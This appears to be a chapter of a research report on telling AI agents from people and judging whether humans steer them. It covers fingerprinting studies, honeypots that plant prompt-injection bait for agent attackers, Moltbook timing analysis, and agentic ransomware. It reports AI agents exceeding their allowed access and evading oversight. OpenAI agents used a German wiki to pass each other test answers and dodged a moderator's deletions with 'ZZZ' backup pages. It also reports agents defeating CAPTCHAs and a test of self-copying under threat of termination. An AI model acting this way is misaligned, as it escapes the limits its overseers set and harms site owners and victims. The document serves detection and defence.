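The study also left out ordinary bots. A pointer that jumps suggests that no person is moving the mouse, but a fixed script also makes the pointer jump. *AI Agent Signals* (2025), by HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, found that every agent it examined relied on Selenium, Playwright or Puppeteer, tools that programmers have long used to control browsers from scripts. Signs of these tools are therefore evidence of automation, but not of a language model. Some marks point to a particular agent. Genspark, for instance, inserted its own toolbar into every page it opened. However, the developer can remove such a mark in the next version, and a script can copy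 it.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, did include ordinary bots. In January and February 2026 they sent twelve tools to decoy websites: three simple page downloaders, the three browser-control tools named above, and six AI agents. They also visited the sites by hand. For each of 1,383 visits they recorded the network address, the first message a browser sends to set up an encrypted connection, and the browser's settings, but not typing or mouse movements. They then trained classifiers to recognise the source of a visit, excluding visits by the page downloaders.

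| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encryption message | 45% |
| Network address and provider | 60% |
| Address and encryption message | 81% |
| Browser settings | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

The network address and encryption message were least useful for recognising agents that ran on the user's own computer, because these share the user's connection and often the user's browser. Agents that ran in a company's data centre were easier to recognise. Some agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to hide them, but this often made them more conspicuous. In stealth mode, the agent Crawl4AI reported a non-standard value for one browser permission and falsely indicated that it had followed links from other websites.

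One strength of this design is that the researchers and the locally run agents used the same two Linux computers, so the classifier couldn't separate them by hardware alone. But all of its human examples came from those two computers. Real visitors use thousands of combinations of browser, settings and privacy extensions, and some of these would probably differ more from the human examples than an agent does. A classifier trained on behaviour could likewise mistake a person for an agent when a password manager fills in a form or a screen reader moves around a page without a mouse.

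Both studies suggest that sites can recognise agents if they prepare to detect them, but existing defences are not enough. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, got past every protection that Fayolle and colleagues tested, including CAPTCHAs, so solving a CAPTCHA is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human.

Most sightings, though, have no fingerprint, because the recording script has to be on the page before the visitor arrives. A volunteer who finds three-month-old posts on a wiki has only the text and perhaps a server log. Even if a site had installed the script, it would have recorded little about the OpenAI swarm because, as Fetterman explains, those agents worked in a text and code environment with no browser.

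### Decoy servers and bait for language models

A honeypot is a decoy server that records what attackers do to it. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research adapted one to pick out language models. Their servers look like badly protected computers but contain messages addressed to an AI, a technique called prompt injection. One is an "important message" to "LLM", with an instruction to enter a made-up command before carrying on with its task. Another offers a secret command that works only with the name of the first US president. A language model may well comply with these requests, which an ordinary attack script cannot understand.

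A curious person may also follow the injected instructions, so the second check is response time. In Palisade's tests, agents running GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read the message and type. Most ordinary bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so the injected instructions are still needed to rule them out. In one session, the visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought the visitor was probably a human attacker.

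In about three months, the servers logged 8,130,731 interactions, eight of which looked like possible agents. The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows a total of 16,629,593 interactions in its latest figures, which run into December 2025. Fourteen of these had passed the bait check, and three, or about one in 5.5 million, had passed both checks.

These figures are counts of attempts rather than of distinct agents. The fourteen attempts came from only seven network addresses, and three of those addresses accounted for ten of the attempts. The three attempts that passed both checks came from three other addresses, one each. With so few hits, even a very low false-alarm rate matters. If one in a million ordinary interactions set off the bait check by accident, there would have been about 17 false alarms, more than the fourteen hits recorded. The true rate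 must be lower than that, but a slightly lower rate could still account for several of the fourteen.

The number of agents the servers missed is harder to estimate. The servers recorded about one hit on the bait per million interactions in the first three months and 0.7 per million afterwards, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few cases. Agents may have stayed rare among attackers of this kind of server, or newer models may have stopped falling for the bait.

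There is some evidence for the second explanation. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, put a similar "important message" on a decoy server and had agents running five recent models attack it. The message asked each agent to report which model it was. In 30 runs, every agent recognised the message as a prompt injection and none gave its model's real name. But they still sent 27 replies to the address in the message, some empty and others with a false name. A false name is almost as useful as a true one for detecting a language model, because a fixed script wouldn't have understood the request.

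The bait still worked in a sense, but it also made the agents suspicious. In 12 of the 21 runs that allowed a fair judgement, the agent went on to call the server a honeypot or trap because of the message, though it kept attacking. An operator could easily tell an agent to leave without replying once it suspects a trap, and the honeypot would then record nothing unusual. Pasquini and colleagues also cite an attack agent that recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and 19% without the list. Palisade built its servers on an open-source honeypot.

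The timing check is also dated. Its threshold is based on GPT-4o, and a newer model that reasons for half a minute before each command would look like a person. An operator can add a delay too, though this reduces how many targets the agent can attack.

Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that never address the model. One poses as a system that holds passwords for electricity substations. To connect, a visitor has to enter the name of the model it uses, and to get the passwords it has to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. On the two decoys that required written text, the researchers identified the right model out of fifteen in 90–92% of runs, mostly because agents gave their model's name when the form required it. Writing style alone identified the model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% for guessing. Style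 is harder to disguise than a name. In a separate test, the researchers told agents running six of the models to misstate which model they were, and could still identify the model from style in 77% of the runs where the agents did so.

These percentages measure how well the decoys distinguish one model from another. No people took part as attackers, so the test couldn't measure how often a person would pass for an agent. A person who pasted in a chatbot's risk assessment would have the chatbot's style.

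Another of their decoys handles that problem better because it tests the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and passes text between them. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model. Hermes Agent, for example, shortens a long key to its first six and last four characters. The decoy leaves such a key where the attacker will find it. If the attacker tries to log in with the shortened version, the key has almost certainly passed through a harness, because a person reading the same file would have seen all of it. Using this and similar quirks, such as how long the software waits for a slow reply, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. The masking clue doesn't work on harnesses that hide nothing, which include OpenCode and Claude Code, and attackers can now read how the decoy works. Still, a small trial on the open internet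 has caught agents whose models and harnesses the researchers had not planned for.

Companies use simpler bait. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, observed in May 2026. An error message contained a hidden marker that referred to another address on the server, and the attacker promptly requested that address. Clark argues that only a language model would have acted on the marker, because a person would have skipped it. The request rules out a person more convincingly than it rules out a script, because many ordinary crawlers follow every address they find. A marker containing a question, like Palisade's, would have been better evidence.

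### Traces in text and code

The attacker's next steps in Clark's case are more informative. It was inside a container, a sealed-off compartment on a server, and looked for ways out. It tested its delivery method with the words "hello" and "world" before sending its real code. It also printed headings such as "===SHADOW===" above its results, which would help a model find the right part of a long output. Careful programmers do both of these things too, so they are weak evidence. But the attacker also chose each new way of trying to break out based on what the last attempt had returned. A fixed script would have more trouble doing that, unless its author had foreseen the results.

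The same problem arises with an earlier intrusion. Sysdig's *AI agent at the wheel* (2026) concludes that a language model chose the steps in real time after the break-in rather than following a prepared plan. According to The Hacker News (2026), one of the company's four reasons was a comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", among the commands used to search for passwords. The comment reads like a model's misplaced note to itself, but a Chinese-speaking hacker could also have typed it. Another reason was that the attacker copied a database without knowing beforehand how it was organised. This is evidence against a script, but a skilled person could do the same.

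Speed and adaptation are much stronger evidence together than separately. In July 2026 Sysdig described a ransomware operation it named JADEPUFFER. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recounts that when one login failed, the attacker worked out why, wrote a correction and ran it within 31 seconds. When a service replied in an unexpected data format, the attacker rewrote the code that read the reply. A script could have done these things only if its author had prepared for both problems. A person could hardly have made the first repair by hand in 31 seconds, though someone using a chatbot might have come close. One quick repair suggests an agent, but a long series of different ones is very hard to explain any other way.

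*Agentic Ransomware Registers First Major Hit* reports that JADEPUFFER's code was also full of plain-language reasoning, including about which targets to attack first. Human attackers rarely annotate throwaway code, whereas language models routinely do. Such comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code but much weaker evidence that a model decided to run it, because anyone can ask a chatbot for a script and run it with the comments still in place.

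Investigators can also mistake ordinary software for an agent. The security company ZeroFox (2026) describes a ransomware toolkit with a component that automatically mapped the accounts and computers on a victim's network. The component looked AI-driven, but researchers reportedly found that it did not rely on a language model reasoning on its own. Such mistakes will probably become more common as more criminals use AI to write ordinary programs.

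People can copy the names that agents choose for themselves, but the way agents use the names is harder to fake. Fetterman points out that labels in the OpenAI swarm can reveal how the agents divided up their work, and an imitator would have to invent a whole division of labour to match. He also describes bursts of activity separated by pauses while the models reasoned. (The regularity of such gaps, which researchers measure with the coefficient of variation, is more useful for testing whether a person is steering.)

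Most of these traces are easy to remove. An operator can tell the model to leave out comments, or delete them with a one-line program before the code runs. The OpenAI swarm was visible largely because its agents had to store their messages on public websites. Attackers who build their own systems for running many agents mostly don't need to do this, so Fetterman expects some of the traces to disappear. The absence of odd names and wordy comments is therefore poor evidence that a person did the work.

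### Directed and undirected agents look the same

None of these methods can show whether anyone told the agent to do what it did. Every agent in the two fingerprinting studies was following a researcher's prompt. In the decoy experiments, Pasquini and colleagues gave each agent one of seven criminal jobs, such as collecting passwords or getting in without being noticed. The methods recognised all these agents even though people had directed them. Claude would have been just as readily recognisable during the GTG-1002 campaign, while people were approving the break-ins.

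In the JADEPUFFER case, it is easy to confuse whether a language model carried out the attack with whether people directed it. The evidence that a language model carried it out is strong, but Forkast reports that people still set up the infrastructure, chose the victim and obtained the first login details. If so, people directed the extortion. Clark writes that the agent in the container case worked "without a human in the loop", but Sysdig could see only the victim's server, so it could not have seen whether a person approved the agent's actions.

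When a visitor takes the first bait, Palisade's servers send another message asking for its original instructions, which might reveal the task and perhaps who set it. Reworr and Volkov describe one visitor that took the bait and answered in a median of 1.7 seconds, so it passed both checks. It did not reveal its instructions, and they could not tell what its operator had asked it to do.

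## Testing whether a human is steering: timing, outages and obstacles

An investigator who can't see an operator's instructions has to look for indirect signs that a person is steering the account. People act at irregular times and can be slow to notice when something breaks. Ning Li's study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is the most ambitious attempt to use such signs, and it relies mainly on when accounts posted.

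### The Moltbook timing study

Moltbook was built around OpenClaw, the program that MJ Rathbun also ran on. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule called a heartbeat, and Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. At each visit the agent reads the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant until the next one. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that an owner who told it to post immediately would make them less even. Li timed only posts, not comments, because agents could also reply immediately when another account mentioned them.

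The data cover the site's first fourteen days, up to 10 February 2026. They include 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts.

Li used the coefficient of variation to measure how evenly an account posted. This is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts (how far they typically lie from their mean) divided by that mean. The division makes it possible to compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily. The coefficient is 0 if all the gaps are equal, and about 1 over a long record if the account posts at completely random moments.

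Suppose an account leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours, and the gaps differ from it by 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0 hours. The squares of these differences average 0.004, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.004, or about 0.063 hours. Dividing this by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.02. A second account leaves gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours. The mean is 5 hours, the squared differences average about 30.7, and the standard deviation is about 5.5 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.1.

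Li calculated the coefficient for every account with at least five posts and sorted the accounts into five classes.

| Class | Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Very irregular | Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

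Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was operating autonomously, and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. By this standard, 15.3% of the classifiable accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were under human influence, and 29.9% fell in between.

### Timers, bursts and short records

A ten-line script that posts the same advertisement every hour has a coefficient near 0, so it would count as autonomous under Li's thresholds, although it contains no language model and a person wrote every word. An owner can also order an agent to promote a coin at each heartbeat, which produces regular timing although a person is directing the conduct. Regular timing suggests that nobody was prompting the account from hour to hour, but it is very weak evidence of who chose what the account did.

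Li's figures suggest that at least half of the accounts classed as autonomous were running on a timer faster than the four-hour heartbeat. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time makes six posts a day, but the median autonomous account made 11.3. Posting twice per visit wouldn't explain the difference. Gaps of a minute would then alternate with gaps of nearly four hours, giving a coefficient of variation close to 1, which is too irregular for an account to be classed as autonomous.

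The opposite mistake is also easy to make, because a heartbeat agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its visits, its coefficient over a long record is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its visits scores about 0.7 and lands in the mixed class, even if its owner never intervenes. It has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. Agents that work in bursts score higher still. An agent that repeats four gaps of one second and a pause of 40 seconds all day has a coefficient of about 1.8, which Li would attribute to a person.

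Of the 55,932 accounts, 46,094 made fewer than five posts, too few to receive a score, so the percentages in the table describe only the other 9,838. The accounts that Li calls autonomous make up 2.7% of all accounts on the site. Five posts is also a very small sample. An account that posts five times at random moments has about a 20% chance of scoring below 0.5, although that chance shrinks quickly with more posts.

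In an earlier version of the paper, dated 7 February, Li accepted accounts with only three posts and found 26.5% regular, 36.8% irregular and 36.7% in between. Three posts leave two gaps, and the coefficient of two gaps, calculated as above, can't exceed 1, so such an account could never count as human-influenced, however often its owner interfered. Li attributes the later shift towards irregular accounts to the exclusion of comments and the longer observation period, but the higher minimum number of posts probably contributed too.

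Li had no accounts with known owner behaviour on which to test the classes. The earlier paper instead checked whether irregular accounts showed other signs of human involvement, and they did, slightly. The owner had a throwaway Twitter account, meaning one with no followers, for 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular ones. Li presented this difference as support for the method.

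Five days later, in the larger dataset, the signals no longer agreed. Neither promotional language nor the type of owner was significantly associated with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li then argued that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement. That may be true, but a comparison can't test a method if agreement and disagreement both count in its favour. Li accepts that the main evidence for the timing classes is now an outage at Moltbook.

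Li concludes that no viral theme on Moltbook began with a clearly autonomous account. Li searched for the first mention of six themes, including machine consciousness, hostility to humans and a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism. Three of the first posters had irregular timing, one was in the mixed class with a coefficient of 0.88, and two had no usable score, so the conclusion rests on four accounts. By Li's standard, 15.3% of classifiable accounts were autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

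### The outage as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that affects some subjects differently from others, so comparing them can stand in for a real experiment. Moltbook went offline after researchers found its database exposed. Its restart on 3 February cancelled every agent's login token, and no agent was supposed to post again until a person reconnected it.

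Li reasons that an owner who prompts an agent by hand notices an outage quickly, while an agent left to its heartbeat stays silent until somebody remembers it. Li's first results seemed to fit. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

These figures have several problems. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper (17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February) are about 68 hours apart. Another passage dates the shutdown to 1 February, which would make 44 hours about right. Yet Li also counts 101 comments from four very active accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been down by either date. The 36.9% is also out of date. It comes from the earlier version, where it matches the share of accounts then classed as irregular. That share later rose to 54.8%, but the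 comparison was left unchanged, including the test statistic. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and making heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

Another result appears to contradict the first. In the three days after the restart, 47.9% of 1,266 accounts had regular timing, up from 9.2% in the period before the shutdown. Li says this is because the heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before their owners returned. But the explanation for the 87.7% figure is that these agents had to wait for their owners. The two explanations can't both be right, and if the restart cancelled every token, the agents had to wait.

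The two percentages could still both be correct, because regular agents may have come back on the second or third day. A simpler possibility, unrelated to how owners behaved, is that the outage itself made regular agents look irregular, because it left a long gap in the record of every account that posted both before and after it. If an agent otherwise posts exactly every four hours, twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 give a coefficient of 1.4, which would classify it as irregular.

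Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second, so the long gap presumably stayed in. If so, nearly every account that had posted before the shutdown and came back within six hours would count as irregular, even an agent that otherwise posted punctually. The 47.9% comes from scoring the three days after the restart separately, which leaves out the long gap, so the same agent would count as regular there. The outage alone could have produced much of the contrast. Recalculating the 87.7% without the gap would settle whether it did.

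Even if the figures were sound, having to log back in would be a weak test of who was steering, because a person had to reconnect every account that returned, whether its timing was regular or not. How soon that happened depended on how closely the owner followed the site. An enthusiast might watch an agent all day without ever telling it what to write, and reconnect it within minutes, while someone who dictates a post once a week might not notice the outage for days. People who prompt by hand probably pay more attention on average, so a quick return is slight evidence of prompting and much better evidence that the account has an operator.

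The accounts that never came back are ambiguous too. Li at first classed 629 accounts as autonomous, and 474 of them posted nothing in the later part of the study. Li suspects that many were experiments that their owners had abandoned, but agents that were still running and that nobody had reconnected would also have posted nothing.

Li also looked at which themes became rarer after the restart, reasoning that content that depended on human effort would fade. Hostility to humans fell the most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But references to "my human" also fell more steeply than consciousness or Crustafarianism, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li traces that phrase to topics that Moltbook itself suggested to agents. A theme can evidently decline sharply even if owners didn't prompt it. The mix of accounts had also changed, and some of the novelty had probably worn off.

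An outage would be more informative if it interrupted the people but left the agents running. Suppose an operator's town loses power while the agent runs in a distant data centre. If the agent continues past points where it would normally wait for approval, nobody in that town was steering it. GTG-1002, the hacking group that used Claude, was quiet at weekends and apparently took a holiday break, which is evidence of the same kind and suggests human control. A website failure could also help if the agents stayed logged in. Agents on a four-hour cycle should return at scattered times during the first four hours after the site recovers, even at night, whereas people would return mostly when they were awake.

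Sometimes an operator causes the interruption. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI. This suggests that somebody was able to stop the agents, but it doesn't suggest that the same people had told them to use the wiki. If anything, an operator who shuts down an activity on discovering it is less likely to have ordered it.

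### Adapting to obstacles

When a moderator deletes an account's pages or a defender closes the hole an intruder was using, the account or intruder has to change tactics. People do this too, so the change alone doesn't show that an agent is autonomous. Four Moltbook accounts that Li believes were working together produced about a third of the comments in the first part of the study. When two of them commented on the same post, the second comment typically followed the first by 12 seconds. Later, the accounts instead sent comments in batches, a tenth of a second apart or less, and then stopped. Li thinks the operators had changed their scripts.

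Ordinary malware also adapts, within limits that its author set. For example, it may carry a list of backup servers and move to the next one when a defender blocks the first. A change alone is therefore weak evidence. Its speed, the hour it happened and how well it fitted the obstacle are more useful.

A response is evidence against human steering if it came faster than a person could have noticed the problem, thought of an answer and sent it. The 31-second repair in the JADEPUFFER ransomware case comes close to that limit. Speed alone isn't evidence against a script, since malware can switch servers in milliseconds. A slow response is only weak evidence of human steering, because an agent may be waiting for its next heartbeat, or its operator may have told it to take its time.

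The time of day matters because a person has to be awake to steer. Kramarz (2026), in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, notes that agents don't tire or need weekends. A single clever fix at three in the morning could come from someone up late or in another time zone, but new fixes at all hours for a week would take a team of people working in shifts. What set off the activity also matters, since an agent that mostly answers people, as MJ Rathbun did, will tend to be active when they are.

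The fit between a response and the obstacle it meets is the hardest of these to prepare in advance. A script can restore a deleted page or repost it under the next name on a list, but it is harder to script a response that depends on working out how a particular moderator deletes pages.

The agents on the German wiki did this. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they began posting collections of links there on 24 May, and a moderator started cleaning up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they recognised that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and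 Satter, 2026) quotes a message in which one agent warned the others that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and named a ZZZ page to try if the current one vanished.

A fixed script could have done this only if its author had foreseen a moderator who worked from A to Z. But a person could easily have thought of the trick, so it isn't evidence against human steering. A person is unlikely to have made the edits by hand, because 13,000 in a week is about 77 an hour, day and night. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day, working part of every evening, while the agents created about 400. These rates are only approximate, because the report gives them for the five days after 19 June, but the edits stopped on 22 June.

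How fast the agents adapted is less clear. The backup pages appeared 17 days after the moderator's first clean-up and three days after the heavy editing began. The agent's warning gave the time as 14:04 UTC, which an investigator could compare with the times of the deletions to see how soon the agents recognised the pattern. An interval of a minute or two would be strong evidence that no person was involved, while one of several hours would be weak evidence either way.

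The best reason to doubt that a person was steering is that the ZZZ pages solved a problem only the agents had. The agents were leaving one another answers to timed tasks, and they used a stranger's wiki because they were supposed to have only read access to the internet. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted them to share answers could have given them a shared folder, without having to get around a moderator in Germany. An outsider would have had little reason to help them with OpenAI's tests. Investigators can ask whether a person would have needed any given workaround, because someone who controls an agent can usually remove an obstacle that the agent has to go around.

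The timing of commands can also help. Fetterman describes a burst-and-pause pattern that comes from the way agents reason. A model issues several commands in quick succession, waits for the results, and reasons about them before the next burst. If the next burst also corrects errors from the previous one, an ordinary script is an unlikely explanation. Someone copying commands from a chatbot would also produce bursts and pauses, but the pauses would be longer, and probably longest at mealtimes and overnight.

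An agent that waits for approval is harder to recognise. In Anthropic's examples from the GTG-1002 campaign, the operator took between two and twenty minutes to review Claude's work. From outside, these reviews might appear as a few unusually long pauses just before the most consequential steps, such as using a stolen password. A slow tool or a long calculation can also cause a pause, so an investigator would want to see several pauses before similar steps. The absence of such pauses would be weak evidence of autonomy, because an operator can approve a step in seconds.

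These signs may not last. Kramarz describes most public attacks by agents so far as loud and reliant on volume, and expects them to become quieter once people train or prompt agents to put stealth ahead of speed. If an agent worked only in office hours and waited ten minutes between steps, its speed and hours would no longer distinguish it from a person. Kramarz adds that a person can prepare agents with files of guidance for different situations. An agent's well-fitted response to an obstacle may therefore be one that a person chose in advance.

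### Private instructions and the Agent Attribution Problem

In March 2026, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues raised a more general objection in *Behind the Prompt*. They argued that nobody can tell from an agent's output alone whether it acted on its own or followed an operator's private instructions. They call this the Agent Attribution Problem and believe better detection tools won't solve it.

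Their argument starts from any post that an agent produced on its own. An operator could have privately told the agent to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time, and the text, timing, community, votes and replies could all have been the same. Outsiders can't see the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, so they can't tell the two cases apart.

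Zerhoudi and colleagues present this as a conjecture and support it with that construction. They simplify by treating every post as either autonomous or directed, although real instructions range from "be helpful" to an exact text with a time and place to post it. They argue that if observers can't distinguish the two extremes, finer classification is impossible too.

The objection applies to everything described so far. An owner can schedule prompts at even intervals, as Li concedes, and the agent would then score as autonomous. Somebody could in principle have told the wiki agents to get round any moderator who deleted their pages. The ZZZ copies would then have been human-directed, even if the agents worked out the details.

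However, two possible explanations may not be equally likely. Someone could have written an instruction to hide test answers from a wiki moderator, but it is hard to think of anyone with a reason to do so. An instruction to praise a new coin is easy to imagine, because the coin's owner would profit. What an investigator knows about the people who might be involved can therefore favour one explanation even when the output fits both. Under the conjecture, output can still be evidence, but it cannot give certainty. The problem is worst when an operator wants to mislead investigators, because the operator would choose instructions that produce the signs they are looking for.

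Zerhoudi and colleagues also identify some evidence that partly avoids the problem. Their argument assumes that the operator gave the instructions before the period under observation. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the response is more likely to be the agent's own. A slow response could be the agent's own or one a person instructed. Even a fast response may follow a standing order, such as to comment on any major news within a minute. In that case, a person asked for comments of that kind but didn't dictate the particular one.

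Agents also leak private information. Zerhoudi and colleagues used text patterns to search 370,737 Moltbook posts and found that 26.8% disclosed information such as credentials, locations or the operator's identity. They treat such leaks as possible signs that a human is directing the agent. The percentage is a poor estimate of how many posts people directed, because mentioning where an owner lives doesn't show that the owner told the agent what to post. A leaked instruction about what to post would be much better evidence. A lack of leaks doesn't rule out human direction, because a directed agent may keep its instructions out of its posts.

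Large groups of accounts can differ even if nobody can classify a single post. To look for such differences, the researchers ranked accounts by signals such as reputation on the site, a verified email address and a proven link to an owner, then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The top group posted less evenly, with an average burstiness of −0.02 against −0.33. On the usual scale, −1 means perfectly even gaps between posts and 0 means random ones, so these averages correspond to coefficients of variation of roughly 0.95 and 0.5.

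Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the top group's posting as more spontaneous, whereas Li's method would treat it as more human-influenced. Either could be right, because owners who verify an email address and link their own accounts may interfere most, or they may run more capable agents that respond to what they read. The comparison shows that the groups behave differently, but not which contains more human-directed posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that behaviour alone can't reveal what proportion of posts are directed.

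Examining the instructions themselves is the best way to resolve the problem, because they aren't part of the output. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that platforms could partly resolve it by disclosing system prompts, but an operator can also steer an agent through later messages or by retraining the model. An investigator therefore also needs the messages from the whole period in which somebody could have ordered the conduct. Anthropic held such logs for GTG-1002, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator never published any.

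The researchers who discovered the wiki agents had only the posts to work from. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they had to make educated guesses, including about whose agents these were, and that OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own. That confirmation did not establish whether anyone at the company had approved the use of the wiki.

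## Survival without an operator, and self-directed spending

OpenAI's confirmation established that the wiki agents had an operator. When nobody comes forward, an investigator has to ask whether anyone is still running the agent. Evidence that the agent has stayed active after its operator left, or that it pays its own running costs, would suggest that nobody is. But software with no language model can do both. A computer worm can spread for years after its author loses interest, and a standing order can keep paying a hosting bill after the account holder dies, until the account is empty. Neither observation means much until the investigator has ruled out such automatic processes.

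### The abandoned PlugX worm

PlugX is malware for controlling other people's computers remotely. Front companies linked to China's Ministry of State Security developed it in 2008, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, and in 2020 the hacking group Mustang Panda made it able to spread through USB flash drives. When someone opens an infected drive, PlugX installs itself on the computer and then infects other drives plugged into it. It also contacts a control server at a fixed internet address and waits for commands.

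A scan on the morning of 21 September 2023 found no machine at that address. Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7 and put a simple web server behind it. Sekoia expected to hear from a few thousand infected machines, but according to *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), the server received about 1,000 requests per second. Between 90,000 and 100,000 different internet addresses contacted it each day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months.

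The number of addresses differs from the number of machines because many internet connections change address from time to time, which inflates the six-month total, and because a whole office can share one address, which lowers it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that during a later clean-up in ten countries, the server sent 59,475 disinfection commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly eleven per address. This could be because several machines shared an address or because machines caught the worm again from a flash drive. Even on a cautious reading, the worm was still active on a very large number of computers.

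PlugX needed no intelligence to keep spreading. People carried infected flash drives from one computer to the next, and the computers' owners paid for the electricity. The program could not detect that its operators had stopped responding, and did not need to. Judged by continued activity alone, PlugX would have ranked as more autonomous than every AI agent known in 2023.

Once Sekoia held the address, it could send commands through it and Mustang Panda no longer could. A single reply was enough to make PlugX delete itself from a computer. Aimé and Meslay also warned that anyone else who took over the address could give the machines arbitrary commands. A program without an operator can therefore acquire a new one, in this case for $7, so any record of a program as operatorless needs a date.

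Sekoia's control was incomplete, because the deletion command didn't clean flash drives and couldn't reach computers with no internet connection. For legal reasons, Sekoia also left the decision to delete to each country's authorities. In the United States, the Justice Department obtained nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025, and removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks. Schneier (2025), in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, quotes an FBI figure of at least 45,000 American IP addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023. Some of those addresses probably belonged to the same machines at different times, but the operation probably didn't reach every copy.

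### What an agent would have to do beyond this

PlugX ran on machines whose owners didn't know it was there. An agent on a rented server is harder to keep running, because rent falls due, passwords stop working and the hosting company can close the account. How the agent handles these problems is more informative than the fact that it is still active, but ordinary automation can handle each of them too.

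| Observation after the operator has gone | Automatic process that looks the same | Fact that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays active | A scheduled program on a prepaid or hacked machine | A response to a problem that the program's author hadn't prepared for |
| Somebody or something renews the hosting | Automatic renewal on a stored card | The card fails, and the agent finds another way to pay |
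| A new login replaces a revoked one | Software that renews its own login tokens | The agent gets the new login by a route that nobody had set up |
| The agent reappears on another machine | A backup system that restarts it on a spare server | The new machine is on no earlier list of spares |

The facts in the last column are forms of adaptation. Like the ZZZ pages on the German wiki, they are weak evidence because a person could also have thought of them. They are evidence of an agent running without an operator only if the investigator also knows that the operator has gone.

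*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of the last row. An agent must keep an AI service available as demand rises and falls, while an automated process repeatedly scales the service down to reclaim resources. In an earlier version of the test, the agent could keep up by enlarging the service where it was. The new version keeps the agent under threat of termination to see whether it will deploy a complete copy of itself elsewhere. Copying in these conditions would show that the agent can move, but not that it was trying to outlive anyone, because an agent told to keep a service running has an obvious reason to make more copies. An investigator in the field who saw only the copies would need to know the agent's task before drawing conclusions from them.

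### Establishing that the operator has gone

An operator's arrest has a known date, so investigators can separate what the agent did before it from what it did afterwards. The arrest doesn't prove that nobody else is controlling the agent, since the operator may have partners, or a relative with the passwords. The evidence is much stronger if the police have also seized the operator's devices, found every login that controls the agent and checked that nobody has used those logins since.

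Account closure is easier to document but covers less. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so closing the account at one company need not have stopped the agent. The company running the model is also easy to overlook. It can cut off any agent that depends on its servers, even if the person who set up the agent has died. An agent that nobody could stop would need a copy of its model's weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model) on machines it can use without anyone's permission. For now that mostly means open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the file, or stolen copies of other models.

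The third kind of evidence is activity that continues after a confirmed shutdown, in which the operator ends every run. Its value depends on how well the operator knows its own systems. OpenAI's undetected second breakout shows that a clean-up can be incomplete, so continued activity doesn't by itself point to an agent with no operator.

An agent may still have an operator even if nobody has claimed it. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward after six days. Embarrassment or a lawyer's advice would keep other operators quiet for longer, and criminals seldom come forward. Some operators have simply forgotten their agents. An owner whose card still pays for a forgotten agent's server every month is funding the agent and can stop it once somebody points this out. Such an agent is neglected rather than operatorless, though it may become operatorless when the card expires.

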